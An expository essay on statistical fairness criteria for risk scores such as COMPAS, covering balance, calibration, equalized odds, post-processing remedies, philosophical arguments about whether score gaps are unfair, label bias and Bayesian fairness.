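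Changing both groups' scores can also achieve balance. Of all balanced scores based on the original ones, the most accurate multiplies A's scores by 0.877 and B's by 1.192, which gives both groups class averages of 0.596 and 0.281. The mean squared error over both groups rises from 0.160 to 0.166, compared with 0.172 when only A's scores change. A partial adjustment leaves some miscalibration and some imbalance. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* mentions a 2025 method by Meike Zehlike and colleagues that adjusts scores according to the priority a user gives to calibration and to balance.

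Rescaling may leave every decision unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule flags the same people before and after A's scores shrink, so the true positive rates stay at 80% and 50%. With a threshold of 0.6, the rule no longer flags anyone in A.

Wei and colleagues treat rescaling as an optimisation problem. They look for the scores that stay closest to the original ones, measured by cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), while keeping the gaps in class averages within a tolerance. The solution replaces a score $r$ with

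$$r^* = \frac{1+\mu-\sqrt{(1+\mu)^2-4r\mu}}{2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ depends on the person's group and original score. A positive $\mu$ lowers the score, a negative one raises it, and at $\mu=0$ the score stays the same. For example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.29 at $\mu=1$ and 0.71 at $\mu=-1$. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm has to find only two numbers per group to determine every $\mu$.

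The target scores $r^*$ can also be used to reweight the training data. Each person appears twice, once as a positive with weight $r^*$ and once as a negative with weight $1-r^*$, and an ordinary model trained on these data approximates $r^*$. Wei and colleagues compared their method with ten others on four datasets. When they applied it after training, its trade-off between accuracy and balance was at least as good as the others' in nearly every comparison. Changing the training data sometimes gave worse results, probably because the new model only approximated the target scores.

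### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues equalize error rates instead of average scores. They keep the scores unchanged and choose a threshold for each group. Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Plotting these pairs gives the group's ROC curve, and randomizing between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point. The best common points lie on whichever group's curve is lowest there, so the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst limits the result for every group.

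In the two-value example, flagging everyone who scores 0.8 gives A a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, while B's rates are 6% and 50%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rates the two groups can share are a false positive rate of 13.5% and a true positive rate of 54%. Achieving these rates requires flagging a random 68% of A's high scorers and none of its low scorers, and all of B's high scorers and a random 8% of its low scorers. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 73%. By chance, about 16 high-risk people in A are not flagged, and six or seven low-risk people in B are.

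Equalizing only the true positive rates is easier. If scores vary continuously, two fixed thresholds are enough and nobody faces a lottery.

Error rates in the example are now equal, but predictive parity still fails because 80% of flagged people in A are positive and only 65% of those in B are. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) starts from randomised thresholds and removes this conflict by changing the stakes of being classified. This relies on people changing their behaviour in response, which a method that only adjusts scores can't bring about.

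### Replacing scores with the base rate

Pleiss and colleagues keep calibration and settle for balance in one class. Their algorithm picks people at random from one group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. Suppose the positives average more in $a$ than in $b$. If a share $\alpha$ of group $a$ gets the base rate $p_a$, its positives average $(1-\alpha)m_{1,a}+\alpha p_a$. Setting this equal to $m_{1,b}$ gives

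$$\alpha = \frac{m_{1,a}-m_{1,b}}{m_{1,a}-p_a}.$$

In the two-value example, $\alpha = 0.18/0.18 = 1$, so everyone in A gets the constant score of 0.5 found earlier. If better data on B raised the average score of B's positives from 0.50 to 0.59, half of A could keep their scores, but the gap between the average scores of the two groups' negatives would still grow from 0.13 to 0.22.

Balancing scores reduces accuracy for the group with the lower error on the chosen measure. For the positive class, this is the group whose positives score higher, usually the one with the higher base rate. For the negative class, it is the group whose negatives score lower, so balancing COMPAS scores among non-reoffenders would mean withholding information about white defendants. The method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the group with its base rate, which makes low-risk people look more dangerous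 and high-risk people look safer.

Pleiss and colleagues object to their own algorithm because it achieves equality by making predictions worse for randomly selected members of one group. Yet they prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error rates if the original scores are the best available. An institution could avoid the randomness by merging neighbouring scores instead, but merging would have to reduce the variance of the scores by just as much to have the same effect on the class averages.

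They tried the algorithm on three datasets and showed the results as plots, without figures for the accuracy lost:

- In the Adult income data, they equalized the average scores of high-earning women and men by withholding information about men. This widened the gap among low earners.
- In data on 906 heart patients, they compared middle-aged people with seniors and counted a missed heart condition as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' weighted costs were already similar, so the algorithm changed little. The groups could still have different mixtures of misses and false alarms.
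- For COMPAS, where calibration rules out balance among non-reoffenders, they recommend collecting more data or better features for black defendants.

Later assessments of the software version are no more encouraging. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias-reduction methods, lists the AI Fairness 360 toolkit's implementation as having no fairness guarantee. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) tested it on COMPAS scores in 50 trials and found that it reduced accuracy a lot and that its fairness results varied widely between trials.

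### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar set a less demanding goal than balance. They want calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates at one known threshold $t$. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because calibration applies to the scores, while equal error rates apply to the decisions made from them.

The first step is to work out which decisions a calibrated score can produce. If everyone who scores at least $t$ is flagged, the flagged people's average score is at least $t$, so at least a share $t$ of them must be positive. Among unflagged people, the share of positives must be below $t$. Both conditions apply in every group. Any decisions that meet them can come from a calibrated score, because everyone flagged in a group can be given the share of positives among them as a score, and likewise for everyone unflagged, as in the earlier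 example with base rates of 50% and 20%.

When the error rates are equal, Bayes' theorem turns these conditions into two inequalities:

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \ge \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-p_L}{p_L}, \qquad \frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}} > \frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}.$$

Here $p_L$ is the lower base rate and $p_H$ the higher one. Flagged people are less likely to be positive in the group with the lower base rate, so that group sets the first limit. The group with the higher base rate sets the second. The common error rates must also lie on or below both groups' ROC curves.

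In the two-value example with $t=0.5$, the true positive rate must be at least 2.125 times the false positive rate. The common point found above meets this condition, with a ratio of 4. At that point, flagged people score 0.80 in A and 0.65 in B, while unflagged people score 0.35 in A and 0.20 in B. As in the earlier example, the scores are not balanced, because the positives average 0.59 in A and 0.44 in B.

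An informative rule can meet both conditions here only if the threshold is between about 0.35 and 0.65. Outside this range, any rule that qualifies flags everyone or no one. More informative features raise the ROC curves and widen the range. The score must also match the threshold people use. If an official switched from 0.5 to 0.7, the rule would still flag 54% of A's positives but none of B's. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version that keeps scores out of an interval around $t$, so that small changes in the threshold don't affect who is flagged. This leaves fewer possible solutions and makes the scores less accurate.

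The algorithm first finds the error rates, shared by all groups, that minimize the decision maker's loss. It then uses linear programming to find the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates. This second stage moves some people to other scores at random. Applied to COMPAS with a threshold of 0.54, which weights a false positive 1.17 times as heavily as a false negative, the algorithm removed the racial difference in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

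Their second test measures the method's downside. They used more than 1,800 features from a US household survey to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. A hypothetical lender approves people who score above about 0.9. The aim was to approve the same share of creditworthy people among those with and without education beyond secondary school, while allowing false positive rates to differ.

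| | Lender's loss | Creditworthy approved, more / less educated | Others approved, more / less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
| Calibrated, equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Most accurate without sensitive features | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

Equalizing the true positive rates increased the lender's loss by 3%, with or without calibration. Leaving out sensitive features, a common practice, increased the loss by 14%, left a gap of 8.5 points and reduced approvals of creditworthy people in both groups.

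### Penalties during training

A developer who controls the training can add the balance gaps to the quantity that the model minimises:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(Y_i,S_i) + \lambda\bigl(\hat\Delta_1^2+\hat\Delta_0^2\bigr).$$

The first term is an ordinary prediction loss, such as squared error. The second penalises the score gaps between groups, measured on the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. If positives score higher on average in A than in B, the penalty favours lowering the scores of A's positives and raising those of B's. But the model can change scores only through the features it uses. For example, it might rely less on prior arrests if they are more common among A's positives. That also changes the scores of everyone else with prior arrests, in both groups.

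Menon and Williamson worked out in 2017 what determines how much such a penalty reduces predictive performance. For yes-or-no decisions with a penalty on group differences among positives, the best rule compares each person's probability of the outcome with a threshold that depends on how likely a positive person with the same features is to belong to the group. If the features that predict the outcome contain no information about the group, the penalty does not reduce performance. If the two probabilities rank people in nearly the same order, closing the gap greatly reduces it. Their result also suggests a simpler procedure of training one model for the outcome and another for the group, then combining them.

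A penalty does not guarantee calibration. Pleiss and colleagues point out that even logistic regression, which is usually well calibrated, can lose calibration under such constraints. In Elzayn and Goldin's COMPAS experiment, miscalibration grew as the penalty increased.

### Accuracy costs in recent experiments

The broadest recent test of separate thresholds comes from Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Narla applied the version in the Fairlearn toolkit to eight prediction tasks, two of which use the same law school data. Choosing thresholds for equalized odds reduced the gap in error rates in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and task. The results for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, show how much the effect varied:

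| Task | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 0.528 | 0.007 |
| Student maths results, by sex | 0.314 | 0.114 |
| Income in a census survey, by race | 0.767 | 0.417 |
| COMPAS, by race | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Use of medical care, by race | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| Consumer loans, by income | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Farm loans, by type of business | 0.073 | 0.177 |

The gap of 1.000 for COMPAS comes from tiny groups. The test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and without such groups the original gap is 0.296. Small gaps often barely changed or even grew, as one would expect when the error in estimating the thresholds is as large as the gap.

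Narla's accuracy figures are for statistical parity, not equalized odds. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points on COMPAS and the census survey, by 7 to 13 points on the medical data, and by up to 16 points on the law school data. These figures overstate how much accuracy fairness takes away. The original models used the default threshold, while the adjusted ones maximised balanced accuracy, which weights both outcome classes equally however rare one is. That change alone can lower ordinary accuracy considerably, and Narla did not measure its effect separately.

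*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) limited the differences between groups to 0.05 on four measures at once: the share of flags, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and predictive parity. Meeting all four limits meant changing about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on a large income dataset. Even an idealised benchmark method lost some accuracy, so part of the loss is probably unavoidable. A tolerance of 0.05 evidently makes the task much easier than exact equality, which changes the decisions for 11% of people in the two-value example.

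### Using group membership when scoring people

Rescaling by group, separate thresholds, base-rate replacement and Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm all require the decision maker to know each person's group when scoring them. A training penalty needs this information only for the training data. Wei and colleagues' method can use either a person's group or an estimated probability of membership. They developed this option because laws against disparate treatment forbid the explicit use of group membership in some applications.

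Balancing scores without using group membership can increase error considerably. Suppose the scorer in the two-value example knows only whether a person's risk is 20% or 80%, and replaces these values with new scores $u$ and $w$, respectively. Since 80% of A's positives and 50% of B's are at high risk, the gap in the positive class is $0.3(w-u)$, which is zero only if everyone gets the same score. The best constant score, 0.41, has a mean squared error of 0.242, while the best balanced score that uses group membership has an error of 0.166.

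Real features usually reveal something about a person's group, so a model without direct access to group membership has more room to adjust scores. But it adjusts them according to how closely each person resembles typical members of a group. A woman whose work history is more common among men may get the correction meant for men.

Removing the group from a model's inputs does not produce balance by itself. Narla's two law school evaluations used the same data, but only one included race as an input. For gradient boosting, the gap in error rates before any adjustment was 0.528 with race and 0.518 without it. For logistic regression, the gap was 0.543 in both cases.

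## Whether unequal average scores are unfair

Among the Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had COMPAS scores about 1.4 points higher on average than white defendants. Whether this was unfair to the black defendants depends on whether people with the same outcome are entitled to the same score.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* bases such a claim on horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect deserve the same treatment. If a court wants to know who will reoffend, two people who won't are alike in the relevant respect, so their outcomes can't justify giving one of them a higher score. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly objected that the non-reoffenders with higher scores had done nothing to deserve them. Elzayn and Goldin add that a large gap is more unfair than a small one.

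### Envy between groups

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, derive equal error rates from what people want for themselves. In their model, each person chooses whether to follow a rule, and an algorithm makes a yes-or-no decision based on the person's group and an error-prone signal of that choice. The algorithm is envy-free if nobody about to be classified would rather belong to the other group. They prove that if people's preferences don't depend on their group, an envy-free algorithm must have equal error rates.

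Suppose everyone wants to avoid a flag, and the algorithm flags 30% of rule-followers in one group and 10% in the other. Rule-followers in the first group will envy those in the second, and neither group will envy the other only if the rates are equal. The same goes for rule-breakers, although it is less clear that their wish for a better chance of escaping detection should count. If people are fined in proportion to their scores, the same argument applies to average scores and leads to balance.

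Equal rates also give both groups the same incentive to follow the rule. In the two-value example, positives score 0.36 higher than negatives on average in A, but only about 0.265 higher in B. With a proportional fine, people in A would save more by following the rule than people in B would.

This reasoning suits a tax audit or a drug test, where the signal comes after the behaviour. A risk score is assigned beforehand, so defendants who stay out of trouble after their COMPAS interview can't lower it, and balance wouldn't equalize their incentives.

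Whether someone would gain by changing groups also depends on whether they keep their own risk. In the two-value example, a person with a 20% or 80% risk gets the same score in either group, so nobody in A who keeps their risk would gain by moving to B. A non-reoffender in A would gain only by exchanging their risk for the typical risk of non-reoffenders in B.

Patty and Penn's approach also supports the other side of the COMPAS dispute. They call an algorithm prejudice-free if nobody would want to change groups after learning their classification, and they show that predictive parity guarantees this under the same assumption about preferences. People's welfare is therefore a reason to want each of two conditions that an imperfect algorithm usually can't meet together when base rates differ.

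### Judging scores by an unknown outcome

A court has to score defendants before anyone knows who will reoffend, so it can't choose to score all non-reoffenders alike. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that it isn't clear what counts as an error when a score predicts the future. If someone with a 20% risk goes on to reoffend, their score of 0.2 wasn't mistaken, but it still lowers the average score of the positive class.

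Balance can still serve as a test once the outcomes are known. Doctors judge a screening test by how often it detects a disease in people who have it, although nobody knows who they are at the time of the test. An auditor can likewise wait two years and then compare the scores of those who didn't reoffend.

The objection is stronger against the idea that non-reoffenders in the higher-scoring group have a special complaint. In the two-value example, ten non-reoffenders in A and four in B have a score of 0.8. All fourteen can say that they did nothing to deserve it, and that uncertain predictions are being used against people who turn out to be harmless. Rescaling A's scores to achieve balance lowers the score of the ten in A to 0.588 but leaves the four in B at 0.8, so it can't resolve a complaint they all share.

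### Equal treatment at every level of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fairness usually means applying one standard to everyone, so that people with the same risk get the same decision, whatever their group. If detaining someone has a cost $c$ and preventing a violent crime has a benefit $b$, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk is at least $c/b$. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the threshold at 25%. Discrimination would then mean using a different threshold for some group, which affects people whose risk is close to the threshold.

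Error rates and class averages also include people far from the margin, so economists call them infra-marginal. They depend on how many members of each group are at low, medium or high risk. The gaps in the two-value example arise because the groups differ in this mix, even though people with the same risk are treated equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel list the average score of the negatives among the quantities that the distribution of risk determines.

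Closing such gaps can mean treating people with the same risk differently. In Broward County, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would be to replace the 25% threshold with 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints the two new thresholds the wrong way round, which is clear because it then says that the threshold for white defendants would be too strict.) A white defendant with a risk of 20% would then go to jail, while a black defendant with a risk of 30% would go free. Black communities could also be harmed, because the victims of violent crime often know the offender. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the paper, concludes that common fairness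 definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that a better policy is available whatever weight one gives to the competing aims.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also equalized false positive rates by blurring the scores of black defendants, giving low-risk and high-risk people their combined average score. The rates became equal only when these scores were barely better than random. Average scores are harder to manipulate this way, because blurring calibrated scores raises the average for non-reoffenders and so would have widened the balance gap among them.

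But a balance gap can disappear for other bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging minor drug offences, mostly against black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence and go free, which lowers the false positive rate for black defendants. The same thing can happen to average scores. If police arrested another 150 people from group A in the two-value example, all with a risk of 20%, A would have 200 people at 0.2 and 50 at 0.8. Its positives would average 0.50 and its negatives 0.235, as in B. The extra arrests would close both gaps without changing anyone's score.

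The problem with this defence of unequal averages is that "the same risk" means the same risk given the information the scorer chose to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that wants to turn away black applicants and therefore scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring the income and credit history that would show many black applicants to be creditworthy. If black and white neighbours default equally often, the scores are still calibrated, and a single threshold looks even-handed.

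A balance test can detect this. Suppose 40% of applicants default in one neighbourhood and 10% in another. If 80% of black applicants live in the first and 80% of white applicants in the second, the average risk score among those who would repay is 0.32 for black applicants and 0.14 for white applicants. But a score built in good faith would also have a gap, because the default rates are 34% for black applicants and 16% for white applicants. If full information explained half of the outcome variance in each group, the gap would still be 0.09. The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the bank's choice of data. Better information helps on either view of fairness. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to applying a single threshold to people's true risks.

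### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a balance gap need not be unfair, even when base rates are equal. He imagines that people receive coins at random and then go at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts who will toss heads, using the number on each person's coin as their score.

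| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin labels | twelve 0.75, eight 0.125 | ten 0.6, ten 0.4 |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people who toss heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who toss tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a condition, fairness does not require that condition.
2. The algorithm that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
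3. It violates both balance conditions.

Therefore, fairness doesn't require balance.

The third premise follows from arithmetic. The labels in room A are further from 0.5, so the scores there vary more, and calibrated scores with unequal variances always produce gaps when base rates are equal. The first premise is just the definition of a necessary condition, so even one artificial case is enough.

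The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The premise is supported by the facts that the algorithm ignores the rooms, that the label is the right evidence to use and has nothing to do with the room, and that no other method would predict better. One objection is that a score can't be unfair if nothing depends on it. Hedden answers that this concedes the algorithm's fairness, and that one could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without making them unfair to the people in either room. Since the algorithm seems perfectly fair, and not just fair on balance, the gap doesn't make it even slightly unfair. This is also a reply to Elzayn and Goldin's view that larger gaps are more unfair.

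The same example violates ten of the eleven statistical conditions that Hedden considers. The exception is calibration within groups, which he defends separately. If the same score implies different probabilities of the outcome in two groups, using it seems to treat people differently because of their group. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

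Random assignment would normally make the two rooms much more alike. If 40 people with these coins were split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance that exactly these people would end up in room A is about 1 in 138 billion. This doesn't affect the argument's logic, because the first premise requires only a possible case. But it matters for real groups, because random sorting won't produce a large gap between thousands of black and white defendants, so such a gap needs an explanation. Hedden accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, for example because the algorithm relies on group membership or a proxy for it. He also stresses that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and has a history of oppression behind it.

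### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues accept that Hedden's argument holds for predictions based only on data about the person concerned. An insurer could, for example, base a driver's premium only on that driver's own record. But most risk scores, including COMPAS, use data about other people. A careful driver may then pay more because others of the same age had accidents. In interviews by Reuben Binns and colleagues, some people accepted predictions based on a person's own past but objected to those based on other people's behaviour.

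Viganò and colleagues explain this reaction by the moral principle that we should treat people as individuals. The principle has exceptions, such as when an emergency doctor uses statistics about a patient's group to save the patient's life. Using other people's data is therefore wrong unless something justifies it, and good results for society may not be enough. The justification might also require that the harm from wrong predictions be proportionate across groups, and equalized odds could make it so. They don't claim to know which condition is right, only that Hedden's coin example hasn't ruled it out.

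They are right that a condition can be unnecessary in general and still be necessary for one kind of prediction. But Hedden has a second version of the argument that is harder to answer. Suppose we randomly assign real people to two rooms and score them with any algorithm whose scores match their probabilities, even one trained on data from thousands of other people. Balance can fail here too, and it is hard to see how the algorithm has become unfair to anyone because of their room. One could reply that proportionate harm matters only between groups with a history of mistreatment. The case for balance would then rest on that history rather than on the difference between a person's own data and other people's.

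The principle also doesn't particularly support balance. If scoring people on the behaviour of others wrongs them, it wrongs people in both groups, and equalizing the average scores doesn't base anyone's score more on their own behaviour.

### What to believe and what to do

Hellman, a law professor, argues that calibration and predictive parity are poorly suited to assessing fairness because they concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. The right action also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In her example, a doctor gives a baby rabies shots after a bat was in the house because untreated rabies is fatal, even though infection is very unlikely.

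The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because losing calibration leads directly to different treatment for people with the same risk. After the rescaling that balances the two-value example, a threshold of 0.6 flags people with an 80% risk in group B but not in group A.

Hellman's own measure is the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate, which is meant to show how a rule trades one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's counts, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. This suggests that COMPAS gives more weight to missed offenders among black defendants and to false alarms among white defendants. But Hellman concedes that this is misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio of mistakes would change even if the courts kept the same standard of proof.

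The problem is even clearer with average scores. For a calibrated, imperfect score, the ratio of the two generalized error rates is $p_g/(1-p_g)$, which depends only on the group's base rate. In the two-value example, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.47 in group B. Hellman expects more accurate algorithms to narrow the difference between groups' ratios. But for a calibrated model's average scores, greater accuracy leaves that difference unchanged, though it usually shrinks the balance gaps.

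Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate. The records behind the base rates may be unreliable, or they may be accurate but reflect past injustice. She gives the example of a parole board that counts childhood abuse against inmates. Even if abuse predicts reoffending, the board is using one injustice as grounds for a further harm, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Both concerns are about the base rates, and one could raise them without looking at average scores. The average scores add a measure of how much the difference in base rates affects people who will not reoffend.

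She also rejects the idea that benefits to other members of a group can make up for unfairness to those who are scored. Suppose an exam gives poor grades to many well-prepared men, so less prepared men who never took it face less competition for jobs. That benefit doesn't make the exam any fairer to the men who took it. Likewise, safer black neighbourhoods could not make up for unfairness to black defendants. This argument weakens Corbett-Davies and Goel's appeal to the welfare of communities, but not their main claim that judging everyone by the same level of risk isn't unfair to defendants in the first place.

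Although Hedden and Hellman reach different conclusions, neither thinks that a gap in average scores is unfair in itself, and both are open to changing what happens to people with high scores instead of changing the scores. A false alarm does less harm if it leads to help with housing or treatment than if it leads to jail. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected, because the statistical properties of algorithms are only vaguely related to what happens to people.

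### Base rate tracking

In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different condition, base rate tracking, which requires the groups' average scores to differ by as much as their base rates do. McNamara used the same condition for the impossibility theorem. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argued that weak calibration is not enough for fairness and that at least base rate tracking is also necessary. Weak calibration is Chouldechova's condition that people with the same score reoffend equally often in every group.

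A weakly calibrated score, taken at face value, can exaggerate the difference between groups. In the two-value example, if every 0.2 is changed to 0.1 and every 0.8 to 0.9, people with the same score still have the same risk in both groups, so the new score is weakly calibrated. But the average score is now 0.50 in A and 0.26 in B, a difference of 0.24, while the base rates differ by only 0.18.

Hedden's coins satisfy base rate tracking, since both rooms have an average score and a base rate of 0.5. Adopting this condition does not avoid the conflict with balance, because the impossibility theorem needs nothing stronger. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for equalized odds. Base rate tracking also does not rule out the bank's practice of scoring people by neighbourhood, because the bank's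 scores are calibrated. Applying base rate tracking to COMPAS requires converting its 1-to-10 scores into probabilities, and the result can depend on the conversion.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in another way, to a condition called Spanning that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. So some of what people value in calibration can coexist with equal error rates, but this doesn't settle whether fairness requires either condition.

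### When arrests stand in for crimes

Everything so far assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. Hellman discusses the 1976 US Supreme Court case *Craig v. Boren*, in which Oklahoma used drunk-driving figures to defend a higher drinking age for men. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because the police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. Corbett-Davies and Goel call such errors label bias and consider them perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

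Label bias affects balance and calibration differently. Imagine two groups, A and B, each with 50 people who have a 20% risk of committing a crime and 50 who have an 80% risk. Every crime in A leads to an arrest, but only half of the crimes in B do, and the police never arrest an innocent person. If a model that predicts arrests uses group membership, its scores will be 0.2 and 0.8 in A, and 0.1 and 0.4 in B. If it doesn't, its scores will be 0.15 and 0.6 in both groups. The average scores are as follows.

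| | Group known: A | Group known: B | Group unknown: A | Group unknown: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Not arrested | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Committed a crime | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Committed no crime | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

An auditor who insisted on calibration would choose the wrong model here. The model that uses group membership is perfectly calibrated to the arrest records, but it gives people in A twice the score of people in B who are equally likely to commit a crime. The other model gives the same score to people with equal risks. It fails a calibration test because, among people with a score of 0.6, 80% of those in A are later arrested, compared with only 40% of those in B.

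Balance for the positive class gives the right answer for both models. The arrested people in B are a random half of those who committed crimes, so their average score is the same as that of all offenders in B. Balance for the negative class is less reliable because a third of the people in B without an arrest committed a crime, and their higher scores raise the average. As a result, the measured gap is too small for the first model (0.10 instead of 0.16) and is 0.09 for the second, where the true gap is zero.

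The advantage of the positive class depends on two assumptions. The first is that, among people who commit crimes, arrest is unrelated to the score. This assumption fails if the police watch people with a record more closely. The second is that innocent people are not arrested. If the police arrest many innocent people in A, most of whom have low scores, these arrests lower the average score of A's recorded positives and can hide a real gap.

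The example also shows when a remedy that Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend for skewed inputs can fail. If black people who sell drugs are more likely to be arrested than white people who sell drugs, past drug arrests exaggerate black people's risk, and a model with race as an input can learn to give those arrests less weight. This works only if the outcome is measured accurately. If the outcome is skewed too, adding group membership as an input can build the difference in policing into the scores, as it does in this example.

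How serious the problem is depends on the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that black and Hispanic people are more likely to be arrested for drug offences than white people who commit the same offences. For violent crime, the racial makeup of people arrested is close to that of the offenders victims report, so arrests for violence are a safer outcome to predict. In lending, a missed payment is itself the event the lender wants to predict, but it is recorded only for people who received a loan.

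## Bayesian balance: fairness averaged over possible models

To tell whether a rule is balanced, a court has to know how common each combination of features is in each group, among people who reoffend and among people who don't. It can only estimate these shares from past cases. If the records contain just 30 reoffenders from a small group, a rule that looks balanced may have a large gap. In *Bayesian Fairness*, Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019) propose calculating how unbalanced a rule would be under each model the decision maker considers possible, then averaging the results, weighted by each model's probability. An early version was titled *Subjective Fairness* (2017) because the choice of rule depends on the decision maker's beliefs, though whether the chosen rule is fair depends only on the true model.

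### The decision problem

A decision maker sees a person's features $x$, such as age and prior convictions, and makes a decision $d$ without knowing the person's outcome $y$ or group $g$. A rule $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(d \mid x)$ of each decision for people with features $x$. It can't use group membership directly. A model $\theta$ assigns a probability $P_\theta(x,y,g)$ to each combination of features, outcome and group. The decision maker's belief $\beta$ is a posterior distribution over models.

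Each decision has a utility $u(y,d)$. In the experiments it is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected utility is simply the accuracy. If $C_\theta(\pi)$ stands for the rule's deviation from balance under model $\theta$, the decision maker looks for the rule that maximises

$$\int \Bigl[(1-\lambda)\,E_\theta[u] - \lambda\, C_\theta(\pi)\Bigr]\, d\beta(\theta).$$

The integral averages over models, weighted by belief. Only utility counts at $\lambda=0$, and only fairness counts at $\lambda=1$. The objective sets no fixed limit on unfairness, so the decision maker chooses $\lambda$ and then finds out how much deviation results.

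Bayesian fairness differs from the "Bayes-optimal fair classifier", which *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) defines as the most accurate classifier that keeps a disparity within a given limit. The paper derives this classifier for a single distribution, with no belief over several possible ones. "Bayes" refers to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a distribution. For statistical parity, the best rule moves the two groups' thresholds away from 1/2 in opposite directions, and moves the smaller group's threshold further. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, raising the larger group's threshold to 0.55 means lowering the smaller group's to 0.30. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates how accurate such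 classifiers can be at each level of disparity. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) describes both Zeng and colleagues' paper and *Bayesian Fairness* as work that places priors over a model's parameters.

### Measuring the expected deviation

A rule is $(\alpha,p)$-Bayes-balanced if

$$\int \sum_{d,y,g}\, \Bigl|\sum_x \pi(d \mid x)\bigl[P_\theta(x,g \mid y)-P_\theta(x \mid y)\,P_\theta(g \mid y)\bigr]\Bigr|^p d\beta(\theta) \;\le\; \alpha^p.$$

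The square brackets compare two shares among people with outcome $y$. One is the actual share who have features $x$ and belong to group $g$. The other is what that share would be if features and group were unrelated within the class. Multiplying by $\pi(d \mid x)$ and adding over all features turns this into the same comparison for decisions:

$$P_\theta(d,g \mid y) - P_\theta(d \mid y)\,P_\theta(g \mid y).$$

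This is zero when the decision is independent of the group among people with outcome $y$. The formula takes absolute values, raises them to the power $p$, sums them over decisions, outcomes and groups, and averages the result over the belief.

With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the sum has a simple form. Let $q_y$ be group A's share of the people with outcome $y$, and $\Delta_y$ the difference between the groups' flag rates in that class. For $p=1$, the deviation under one model is

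$$4\,q_1(1-q_1)\,|\Delta_1| + 4\,q_0(1-q_0)\,|\Delta_0|.$$

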